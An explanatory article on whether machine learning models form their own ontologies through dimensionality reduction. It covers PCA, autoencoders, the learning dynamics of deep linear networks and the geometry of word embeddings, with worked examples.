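# Do machine learning models form their own ontologies through dimensionality reduction? The evidence, and what it means for interpreting learned representations

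## What would it mean for a model to have its own ontology?

In computing and in AI safety research, an ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a person or system uses to describe a domain. A botanist's ontology contains trees, maples and the relation "is a kind of". For decades, many artificial intelligence researchers wrote such sets down for computers. Neural networks now dominate the field, and nobody has to give them a list of the kinds of things in the world. A neural network is a large mathematical function with numerical settings called weights, which a program adjusts during training, example after example, until the outputs improve. Yet the numbers that a trained network computes on the way to its answer often place dogs near cats and far from cars. Researchers disagree about whether such groupings amount to an ontology of the network's own, and about whether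 they arise because training compresses the data into fewer numbers, a process called dimensionality reduction.

### Activations as points in a space

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, the activations. If a layer has a thousand units, its activations can be read as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. That point is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe how image networks move from colours and textures in their early layers to shapes and objects in later ones. The same photograph therefore has a different position in each layer's space, so any claim about how a network represents a dog should specify the layer.

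A direction is an arrow in this space that specifies how much each coordinate changes. To find how far a point lies along it, researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry of the arrow and add the results. If the total is high for pictures of red things and low for everything else, they say that the direction represents red. Directions sometimes add up in ways that make sense to people. Keser and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that in some image classifiers the vector for green plus the vector for wood gives the vector for tree.

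A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Which points count as close depends on the distance measure. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin, so two points can be close by one measure and far apart by the other. Some clustering methods also return groups even when the data has none. Hierarchical clustering, in its usual form, repeatedly merges the two nearest groups until one remains. This produces a tree for any set of points, even random ones, so a tree alone is poor evidence that a network sorts things into kinds.

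### Dimensionality reduction and the autoencoder

Dimensionality reduction means describing data with fewer numbers than the original while keeping as much as possible of a chosen kind of information. For example, a flat map of a landscape keeps position and drops height. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method, keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same job by learning. Its encoder f turns an input x into a code f(x), and its decoder g turns the code back into something the size of the input. In the classic design, the code has fewer numbers than the input. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error. *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Clustering with Dimension Reduction* (2026) gives the usual form of this error as the sum over all examples of the squared distance ‖x − g(f(x))‖². The input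 serves as its own target, so the method needs no labels. The smaller code forces the encoder to lose information. According to *Modern Dimension Reduction* (2021), this loss is deliberate, because the decoder can then succeed only by picking up non-random structure in the data.

In a toy case, an encoder compresses four yes-or-no properties into one number, (legs + moves − leaves − roots) / 4. The decoder outputs 0.5 plus that number for each animal property (legs and moves) and 0.5 minus that number for each plant property (leaves and roots).

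| Input | Legs, moves, leaves, roots | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Oak | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Rose | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Worm | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |

One number is enough to reconstruct the dog, the cat, the oak and the rose without error, and it separates them into two groups even though the word "animal" appears nowhere. The same number cannot represent an animal without legs, so the worm's reconstructed value for legs is three quarters of the way from "no" to "yes", and its squared error is 0.75.

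The grouping in the toy example is learned, but a person chose the four columns it is based on. Real systems also depend on human categories, to different degrees. A network that learns from raw pixels depends on them less than the toy example does, while a network that learns from text arguably depends on them a good deal, since words already reflect the categories of the people who wrote them.

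### Three uses of one word

The oldest use of "ontology" is in philosophy, where it means, to a first approximation, the study of what there is (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic and Ontology*). This includes whether there are numbers or a god, and what the most general features of existing things are. Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*, reduced the subject to the question "What is there?" He also argued that someone who says there are prime numbers between 1000 and 1010 is committed to an ontology that contains numbers, whether or not numbers exist. We can therefore study what a speaker is committed to without deciding whether the speaker is right. Quine also wrote of "one's ontology" as something each person has, basic to the conceptual scheme through which that person interprets experience.

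That is close to what people mean by a model's ontology, but Quine's test works on sentences. It identifies what would have to exist for them to be true. A layer of activations contains no sentences, so we need another test to determine a network's commitments.

The older question of what really exists also applies here, as the question of whether networks discover patterns that exist independently of them or only construct useful ones. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) argues that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on the same ones, which can be tested. Culcu also sorts five works on machine learning by their unstated answer to the question, and finds that three treat learned structure as a construction and none treats it as existing independently in nature. Because one person sorted only five works, this is little evidence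 of what the field as a whole believes.

In computer science, an ontology is something people write. Keser and colleagues use a standard definition, in which an ontology combines a vocabulary of concepts ("is a dog") and relations ("is similar to") with a set of assumptions in formal logic that tie the vocabulary together, such as that every dog is an animal. WordNet, a database of English from Princeton University, is a well-known resource similar to an ontology. It groups synonyms into sets that each stand for one concept and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". For example, "is a kind of" links lead from "sugar maple" to "maple", then "tree", then "plant". WordNet held more than 90,000 word senses and more than 116,000 links when Miller (1995) described it in *WordNet*.

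Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, aimed to write down common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reports that Cyc contains tens of millions of hand-written assertions, which the staff found by looking for places in ordinary text where the writer had relied on the reader to know something. If somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were replaced with "roof", it would refer to the barn. So Cyc needs to contain the facts that horses have heads, that barns have roofs and that barns do not have heads. Lenat and Marcus place Cyc and large language models at opposite extremes. Anyone with access to Cyc can look up its categories, whereas essentially none of the knowledge in a language model is explicit.

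Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, use the word in a third way, to mean the set of objects, categories and actions over which a mind reasons. *Deconfusing Ontology in AI Alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives this definition and explains why the field cares about ontologies. Beliefs and goals are about things, so if researchers could identify which things figure in a network's computation, they could describe the network's beliefs and goals in those terms. The problem of finding these things is called ontology identification. Ontology mismatch occurs when the network's categories do not correspond one to one with human ones. In the extreme case, which *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers, no faithful translation exists.

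Something can be an ontology in one of these senses but not in another. WordNet is an ontology in the computer scientist's sense, although the database does no reasoning. A network might reason with categories that nobody has written down and that correspond to nothing real. People who ask whether a model has "its own" ontology usually mean the alignment sense, which is the least precise of the three.

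### Splitting a system into an ontology and a reasoner

*Deconfusing Ontology in AI Alignment* tries to make that sense exact, mainly in order to attack it. Let F be the whole system, a function from inputs to outputs. An ontology O is a function from inputs to some internal space, and a reasoner R is a function from that space to outputs, such that

F(x) = R(O(x)).

First, O re-describes the input in terms of the system's categories. Then R combines that description with beliefs and values to pick an action. The post calls this two-step picture biphasic cognition. It places no conditions on O, but R must be equivalent to some process of symbolic reasoning, such as a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities). "Equivalent" means that the parameters of R can be paired off with those of a symbolic reasoner that gives identical outputs.

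Without that condition, F(x) = R(O(x)) would hold for any system, because O could leave the input unchanged and R could be the entire system. An autoencoder has the same form by design, with the encoder as O and the decoder as R. But the decoder in the toy example only adds and subtracts, which few people would call reasoning about animals.

The post distinguishes two readings of the equation. On the looser one, F only has to be representable as R after O, whatever steps the machine actually takes. On the stricter one, when F is written as a long chain of basic arithmetic operations, there must be some k such that the first k operations make up O and the rest make up R. A table that stores the right answer to every question about one family shows the difference. On the looser reading, it has an ontology of parents and children, because it gives the same answers as a program that stores who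 is whose parent and deduces the cousins. On the stricter reading, it has none, because no step of the lookup involves a parent. Someone who wants to find a network's categories by looking inside it needs something like the stricter reading.

One objection is that there may be no clean split. In an image network, the later layers often perform the same sort of operation as the earlier ones, so what looks like reasoning about features assembled earlier may just be more filtering, with abstractions scattered along the whole length of the network. Another objection is that there may be many splits, with several cutoffs that work equally well, or several pairs of O and R whose internal descriptions do not match. It would then be a mistake to speak of *the* ontology of the network. The post adds that if every cutoff worked, the idea would add hardly anything to the picture of scattered abstractions.

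Both objections rest on a complaint about evidence. The two-step picture comes from how thinking feels from the inside, and the post compares it to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists took for granted and kept adjusting to fit what they saw. Some systems do have a separate world model and decision-maker, but engineers built them that way, so they are not evidence that the division arises by itself. The post also denies that the "gooder regulator theorem" of the alignment researcher John Wentworth applies here, though it accepts the proof. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a system that performs optimally while storing as little as possible must build an internal model equivalent to the best probabilistic estimate of the state of the world. But the theorem assumes that only the model part can retain anything from training, whereas training normally shapes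 every part of a neural network. It also requires success on an arbitrarily large set of tasks, which no real network faces.

One commenter on the post accepts the split as a simplified setup and offers two others. If a system's hypothesis about the world is a program, its ontology is the variables and functions defined in that program. If the system is a Bayesian learner that explains its raw data with hidden variables, its ontology is those variables and their relations to each other and to the data. In both cases, ontology is mostly how a system factors its model of the world into parts, and no single cutoff between perceiving and reasoning is needed. This seems the best answer to the first objection. It doesn't answer the second, because one can often factor the same model in several ways.

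Another commenter replies that talk of ontologies is often about powerful future systems, which many researchers expect to be more agent-like, rather than every existing network. This is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't help someone interpret a present-day network. In the third comment, ontology means telling one thing from another, a standard so low that a light sensor that switches a voltage above a certain brightness already has one. On this view, the real disagreement is over how complex an ontology we may credit a system with.

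### Three claims of rising strength

If a light sensor has an ontology, then of course a neural network has one, and the answer is not worth much. It is more useful to separate what people might be asserting when they say so:

- The structure claim: the representation has structure that nobody labelled.
- The kinds claim: that structure is stable and divides inputs into kinds.
- The use claim: the model uses those kinds to compute its outputs.

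The structure claim is easy to satisfy. The toy autoencoder satisfies it when the dog and the cat share a code. To support the claim, a researcher has to show that the arrangement of points follows some property that was not among the training labels, and that the pattern is not an artefact of the plotting method.

The kinds claim also requires something like a boundary, which must survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random start for training, a new sample of data, or a different measure of distance. The worm's code of 0.25 lies between the dog and the oak, and with enough creatures like it in the data, the two groups could blur into a continuous scale. The groups found can also depend on the method. Keser and colleagues extract a tree of categories from networks trained on both images and text. They feed in class names, apply hierarchical clustering to the resulting points,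 and name each branch after the nearest concept in a ready-made list. How plausible the tree looks depends partly on the network and partly on the phrasing, since putting "a photo of a" before the class name improves it. The branch names also come from people. Such a tree is evidence of structure, but it doesn't settle whether the network itself divides the classes that way.

A stable grouping may also go unused, since a network's activations can contain information that no later layer draws on. The direct test is to move the activations from one cluster to another, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes as it should. In the toy autoencoder, this succeeds trivially. Changing the code from 0.5 to −0.5 gives the dog leaves and roots, because the code is the decoder's only input. A large network has many routes from input to output, so only an experiment can settle whether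 it uses the grouping. The use claim is weaker than the split into O and R, since the later computation need not look like symbolic reasoning. But it is the claim that matters for alignment, where the point of knowing a system's categories is to know what it acts on.

None of the three claims requires the kinds to be good ones. Keser and colleagues illustrate this with a frog, a cat, a dog and a horse. One network might separate the frog from the three mammals, while another might group all four by the usual background of their photographs. If the second network's outputs depend on that grouping, then backgrounds are part of its ontology, even if they have little to do with the animals themselves.

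## Why does compressing data produce categories?

In the toy autoencoder, one number separated animals from plants, but a person had chosen the formula for that number. A trained network learns its formulas by adjusting its weights. For networks that only multiply and add, mathematicians can work out in advance what training will produce, which depends on which properties tend to occur together in the data.

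### Principal components and singular values

PCA subtracts the average point from every point, then finds the direction along which the points spread out most. Each later direction is the one with the most spread among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. Keeping the first k directions means describing each point by its positions along them, and no other flat k-dimensional summary gives a smaller total squared error.

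SVD works on any table of numbers. Let Y be a table with a row for each property and a column for each item. The SVD writes Y as a sum of modes:

Y = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, the vector v gives a weight to every item and the vector u to every property. The product uvᵀ is a table in which each entry is its property's weight times its item's weight. The singular value s is the strength of the mode. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries in Y, so each mode accounts for a share of that sum. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that the best approximation of Y with k modes keeps the k strongest. If we first subtract each property's average over the items, the modes are the principal components.

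We can find the modes by hand from the inner products between items. For yes-or-no properties, the inner product of two items is the number of properties they share. The vectors v are the eigenvectors of the table of inner products, so multiplying them by the table scales each one without changing its direction. The scaling factors, called eigenvalues, are the squares of the singular values.

### Four items and seven properties

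Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain modes with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A slightly longer version of their example has seven properties. All four items grow. The canary and the salmon move, while the oak and the rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The inner products are then:

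| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If every item gets a weight of 1, each row adds up to 7, so (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 7. With the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the canary's row gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 and the oak's row gives −3, so the eigenvalue is 3. The contrasts (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both give 3 − 2 = 1. Scaled to length 1, the modes are:

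| Mode | Eigenvalue | Singular value | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | What the items have in common |
| 2 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Animal or plant |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | Canary or salmon |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | Oak or rose |

The eigenvalues add up to 12, the number of times that an item has a property. One mode therefore preserves 7/12 of the total, or 58%, and two modes preserve 10/12, or 83%. The effect of dropping the others is easiest to see in the reconstructed description of a single item, the canary:

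| Modes kept | Grow | Move | Roots | Fly | Swim | Bark | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one mode, the canary is described as an average living thing. With two, the canary and the salmon are both described as an average animal, so they sit at the same point. Six of the seven properties vary to some degree between animals and plants, so a mode that captures this contrast removes a lot of error. Only two properties separate the canary from the salmon, and the best two-mode approximation leaves that difference out.

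The first mode isn't really a category, since it has the same value for every item. PCA removes it by subtracting each feature's average. The animal–plant contrast then becomes the first principal component and accounts for 3/5 of the remaining variance.

Modes 3 and 4 are equally strong. If the model keeps only three modes, the third can separate the canary from the salmon or the oak from the rose. It can also be a blend, such as one that separates the canary and oak from the salmon and rose, with exactly the same error. The data don't determine the choice, which will matter for whether a model contains one correct list of concepts.

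### A linear autoencoder finds the same subspace

An autoencoder is linear if its encoder and decoder only multiply and add. The encoder is then a matrix W₁ that turns n numbers into k, and the decoder is a matrix W₂ that turns k numbers back into n. For any given weights, all outputs W₂W₁x lie in one flat subspace with at most k dimensions. Training the autoencoder therefore means finding the k-dimensional subspace that loses the least, which is the same problem PCA solves.

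Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that the error has a unique minimum, at which the network projects the data onto the subspace of the first k principal directions. In a separate paper, Baldi explains that the error has no other local minima in which training could get stuck, but it has many saddle points, where the slope is zero but the error can still fall in some direction. Saddle points with a low error are harder to leave because fewer directions reduce the error.

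The minimum determines what the whole network computes, but not its individual weights. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) point out in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that we can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse without changing the output. A two-unit code for the four items could thus have one unit for "living thing" and another for "animal rather than plant", or one unit that is active for the two animals and another for the two plants. Kunin and colleagues proved that penalizing the squared size of the weights restores the principal directions, which can then be calculated from the decoder.

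Training doesn't always reach the minimum, either. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) analyses autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. If the weights start out large and the data do not vary in some directions, training can get trapped in those directions and never align with the principal subspace. Sharing the weights matters because it introduces local minima that Baldi and Hornik's networks do not have.

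### Why strong distinctions come first

Saxe and colleagues study the order in which a network learns. Their network takes an item as input and predicts its properties as ŷ = W₂W₁x, with a hidden layer between the two matrices. After each example, the training rule changes the weights slightly to reduce the squared error. To solve the equations exactly, they assume that the learning rate is low, that the initial weights are small and random, and that the inputs are uncorrelated, as they are when each item has its own input unit.

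Under these assumptions, what matters is the SVD of the correlations between inputs and outputs. With one input unit per item, this is the SVD of the property table, apart from a constant factor. The network's map from items to properties always consists of the same modes as the data, and training only changes their strengths. If a is the current strength of a mode and s its final strength, then

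τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor a appears because the update to each layer is proportional to the weights in the other layer. While both layers are weak, hardly anything happens. As they strengthen, learning accelerates, and it slows down again when the remaining error s − a approaches zero. The result is an S-shaped curve:

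a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the initial strength. If a mode starts at a very small strength ε, the time it takes to come within ε of its final strength is

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

A mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. In the four-item example with ε = 0.001, the network learns what all living things share by 3.0τ, the animal–plant contrast by 4.3τ, and the two finer contrasts by 6.9τ. A network without a hidden layer can represent the same final answer, but it learns all four modes at about the same time. Its learning time follows the formula t = τ ln(s/ε), which gives 7.9τ, 7.5τ and 6.9τ.

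The same theory gives the items' positions in the hidden layer. Apart from an arbitrary rotation, each coordinate of an item is its weight in a mode times the square root of that mode's current strength. When the network has learned only the first two modes, the canary and the salmon are at the same point, 1.32 from the oak and the rose. After complete training, the canary is 1.41 from the salmon and 1.65 from the oak. So the items divide cleanly into two kinds only during training, or in a network too narrow to hold the weaker modes. In a wide, fully trained network, the animals are still closer to each other than to the plants, but the difference is small.

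Learning in this order also produces temporary mistakes. For the statement that salmon fly, the first two modes each contribute +0.25 and the third contributes −0.5. With the same starting strength as before, the network's prediction rises from nearly zero to about 0.38 and then falls back, although no example included a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer never makes such mistakes.

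Four hand-picked items might be a special case, so Saxe and colleagues also generated data from a simulated evolutionary tree, in which properties pass down the branches and occasionally change. They calculated that the modes follow the branches and that broader distinctions have larger singular values. A deep linear network trained on such data must therefore separate the broad groups first. In an earlier simulation by Rogers and McClelland, a nonlinear network followed the same order. It separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

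The theory also gives a threshold below which a category is too faint to learn. Suppose that a table has N_o items and N_f features, and that a category consists of K_o items that tend to share K_f features. A feature of the category is present with probability p in its members, and the background probability is q. The coherence of the category is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f).

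If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. This threshold is quite low. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, 40 items that share 40 features are enough to exceed it when the factor in square brackets is 1. This helps the kinds claim by specifying when a grouping stands out from the noise.

However, the mathematics is not specific to categories. When Saxe and colleagues replaced the tree with items arranged in a ring, the modes were smooth waves around the ring, with no boundaries. Compression keeps whatever pattern is strongest, so it produces categories only if the data are already grouped that way. Even for trees, the theory does not fully match how people categorise. It normally favours the broadest categories, while people are often quickest to name things at a middle level, such as "bird". Saxe and colleagues can reproduce this only by assuming that middle-level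 categories differ strongly from each other.

### An early test on real text

Long before this theory, psychologists had applied the same mathematics to an encyclopedia. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) wanted to explain how children learn more word meanings from reading than the passages seem to teach. They suspected that using the right number of dimensions could explain the difference.

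They illustrate this with three houses. Someone estimates that house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. On a flat map, these distances form a triangle. If we then learn that the houses are all on one straight road, the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two, so the best compromise is 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Reducing the number of dimensions changes all three estimates, improving them if the road really is straight and making them worse if it is curved.

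Landauer and Dumais's method, latent semantic analysis, does this for words. They took the beginnings of 30,473 articles from an encyclopedia for young students, about 4.6 million words. They made a table with a column for each article and a row for each of the 60,768 words that appeared in at least two articles. Each cell was based on how often the word occurred in the article, with less weight for words spread evenly over many articles. They then applied SVD and kept about 300 modes, so that each word became a list of 300 numbers. Two near-synonyms such as "overweight" and "corpulent" may seldom occur in the same article, but they occur alongside similar words, which brings their lists closer together.

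They tested the result on 80 multiple-choice questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, each asking which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word. The program picked the word with the smallest angle to the given word and scored 64.4%. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions.

The score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, it was 13% with two or three dimensions, between 45% and 53% in a broad region around 300, and 16% with no reduction. Landauer and Dumais chose the best number by looking at the test scores, which inflates the result a little but can hardly explain a threefold difference. That difference is good evidence that the reduction itself helped raise the score, at least for this method and this amount of text.

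The method learned a rather loose kind of similarity. Landauer, Laham and Foltz, in *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition*, found that antonyms were as close together as synonyms, with average cosines of 0.18 and 0.17 respectively, compared with 0.01 for unrelated words. The method also ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In terms of ontology, it recovers some information about which things belong together but very little about how they are related.

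### From word counts to lines, circles and trees

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Such a vector is called a word embedding. Researchers can now derive much of the geometry of these embeddings from word counts. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and let P_i and P_j be their overall frequencies. As Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain, the relevant quantity is the normalised co-occurrence

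M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

The entry M_ij is 0 if words i and j occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. When M_ij is near 0, it is close to the logarithm of P_ij / (P_iP_j). In a slightly simplified version of word2vec, training makes each coordinate of the embeddings, taken across all words, equal to an eigenvector of M times the square root of its eigenvalue, starting with the largest eigenvalue. M plays the same role here as the inner products in the four-item example, so the next step is to find which eigenvectors real word counts produce.

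When attributes are discrete, compression explains why the word2vec vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) assume that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and male, and that each attribute independently affects which words it appears with. The co-occurrence ratio is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. The eigenvectors of the matrix of these logarithms are built from the attributes alone, so a word's embedding is a constant plus a separate contribution from each attribute. If "king" is (royal +1, male +1), "man" is (−1, +1) and "woman" is (−1, −1), then king minus man plus woman is (+1, −1), which is "queen".

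In this model, the analogy holds exactly. Korchinski and colleagues also tested real word counts from Wikipedia on a benchmark of 19,544 analogies. Accuracy rose as they kept more eigenvectors and then levelled off, and it was higher for the logarithm than for the raw ratio, as their theory predicts. A direction for "royal" is some evidence that embeddings contain properties as well as groups of similar things.

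Months of the year have no such yes-or-no attribute. Karkada and colleagues assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and February are related in the same way as June and July. Shifting every month by one place then leaves the matrix unchanged. The eigenvectors of any matrix with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. For month number m, the slowest pair is cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which are the coordinates of twelve points on a circle. Slow waves have larger eigenvalues than fast ones, so the circle appears in the first two principal components. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve.

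Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings and large language models. They also deleted all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia matrix of 25,000 words. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months (excluding "May", which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, so the time of year affects much of the matrix, and changing a few entries has little effect. When they used non-seasonal words such as "one" to "seventeen" instead, the circle did not come back.

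Like the ring of items, the circle of months is learned structure without kinds, even though people divide it into seasons.

### A taxonomy in word2vec and Gemma

In May 2026, Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* extended this approach to hierarchies, which had remained unexplained. They take the hierarchy from the "is a kind of" links in WordNet. Their central assumption is that the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the number of links between them in the hierarchy. They also assume that co-occurrence is positive and falls as the number of links grows, and they ignore random variation. The main proof assumes that the hierarchy is a perfectly regular tree in which every node above the bottom level has two branches.

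In such a tree, swapping the two branches below any node leaves all the distances unchanged, so every eigenvector can take one of two forms. Some depend only on how high up a word is in the tree. The rest each contrast the two branches below a single node, with opposite signs on the two sides and zero everywhere else. The matrix for the contrasts in a small subtree is one corner of the matrix for a taller subtree, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot be smaller than that of its corner. The main contrast at the top of the tree therefore has an eigenvalue at least as large as those further down, and PCA finds the broad splits before the fine ones. In a tree of organisms, the contrast between plants and animals comes first, followed by two tied contrasts, one between birds and fish and the other between flowers and trees. The four-item example shows the same pattern, but Nava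 and Wyart derive it from word counts rather than a table of properties.

To check the central assumption, they counted how often words appear together in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. The average co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially, by about 70% with each extra link between two words. It still fell when they compared only word pairs whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth.

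The test of the prediction involved a good deal of selection. Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that had one clear meaning in WordNet and matched a single entry in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave each noun a single parent in the hierarchy. They then sampled regular trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each top word, and measured how well the leading eigenvectors of the embeddings matched the predicted ones. Because of the ties, they compared whole subspaces instead of single directions. A perfect match scores 1, and a random subspace with k of the 15 dimensions would score k/15 on average.

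For word2vec, the match was well above what Nava and Wyart got after shuffling the words, and it also beat a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree. Only 21 words in the selected vocabulary had enough descendants to form such trees, but the result held for most of the 144 words that could head a tree of seven. Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence matrix instead of training a network, so this part of the experiment shows only that ordinary text contains the predicted pattern. The claim that training picks up the pattern rests on the earlier mathematics.

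Gemma is a harder test because it was trained differently. Nava and Wyart used its unembedding vectors, the 2,048 numbers per vocabulary entry from which the model calculates how likely each word is to come next. These also matched the prediction substantially better than shuffled words did. Nava and Wyart then gave single words such as "Cat" to Gemma and a small Llama model from Meta, and took activations from the middle layers. These matched the prediction much less closely, though still better than the controls. Text statistics therefore seem to explain the geometry at the output end of a language model better than the geometry inside it.

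Park and colleagues had proposed that the step from "animal" to "bird" should be at right angles to the direction for "animal", so that a model can change the type of animal without affecting whether something is an animal. This is approximately true in Gemma, but Nava and Wyart found almost the same angles in vectors they had built from their co-occurrence formula alone. They conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that word statistics are enough to produce the angles, so the angles alone are no evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The experiment does not establish whether Gemma acquired the angles this way.

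There is some reason to expect compression to produce categories. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) argues that training a model to predict the next word implicitly factorises a matrix of which words can follow which contexts, and that the model learns the stronger factors first, as in the theory of Saxe and colleagues. In a small artificial language with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest factor separates plants from animals and the next separates mammals from other animals. Many of the other factors have no obvious meaning on their own, and people can recognise a category only when factors are combined. For example, the signs of three factors together pick out cats. The analysis treats the vector for each context as freely adjustable and assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words. Real models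 have far fewer dimensions than that. Gemma, for example, has 2,048 for about 256,000 vocabulary entries.

### What the linear theories leave out

All of these theories work with relations between pairs, such as how often two words occur together, but some structure doesn't show up in pairs. Suppose there are three yes-or-no properties, and the third is present exactly when only one of the first two is. If all four combinations of the first two are equally common, every pair of properties is uncorrelated and PCA finds no structure, even though the first two properties determine the third. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) studies a related case, where a linear autoencoder entirely misses a hidden direction in the data that a nonlinear one can learn. Linear theory can therefore explain why some categories appear in a network,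 but it cannot rule out others. Saxe and colleagues list causal structure and who or what plays which role in an event among the things their model cannot capture.

Another gap in the explanation is how context changes a word's representation. A word embedding has a single vector for "May", whether it is the month or the verb, while a language model computes a new representation each time the word occurs. Karkada and colleagues observed that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer, but their theory doesn't explain how this happens. Nava and Wyart avoid the problem by excluding ambiguous words.

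The theories also take the task as given, although the task can determine which categories a network learns first. Suppose we add four properties to the original seven. The canary and the rose are kept at home and bought for their looks, while the salmon and the oak live in the wild and are valuable as raw materials. The animal–plant contrast still has an eigenvalue of 3, but the new contrast between the canary and rose and the salmon and oak has an eigenvalue of 5. A network that has to predict all eleven properties will therefore separate household items from wild ones before it separates animals from plants.

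## Which categories have networks been found to learn without being told?

Most networks in use are nonlinear. They apply simple functions between the multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Mathematicians can rarely work out in advance which categories such a network will learn, so researchers have to train one and examine what it has learned.

### Digits and news stories

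In 2006, two computer scientists at the University of Toronto showed that autoencoders with many layers could beat PCA on real data. Earlier attempts had mostly failed because training from random weights got stuck. The researchers instead trained the layers one at a time, each on the output of the one below. They then joined the layers into an encoder and a decoder and trained the whole network to reduce the reconstruction error.

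One of these autoencoders compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 30 numbers. On a sample of new images, one for each digit, its average squared error was 3.00, compared with 13.87 for PCA with 30 components. Another version used two numbers per image, and the ten digits formed clearer groups in a plot of these codes than in a plot of the first two principal components.

The same method worked on 804,414 news stories, each described by the frequencies of the 2,000 most common word stems. The researchers trained the autoencoder on half of the stories to compress each one to a code of ten numbers. They then used every story in the other half as a query and checked whether the stories with the most similar codes had the same topic label. The autoencoder clearly outperformed latent semantic analysis, which Landauer and Dumais had applied to an encyclopedia.

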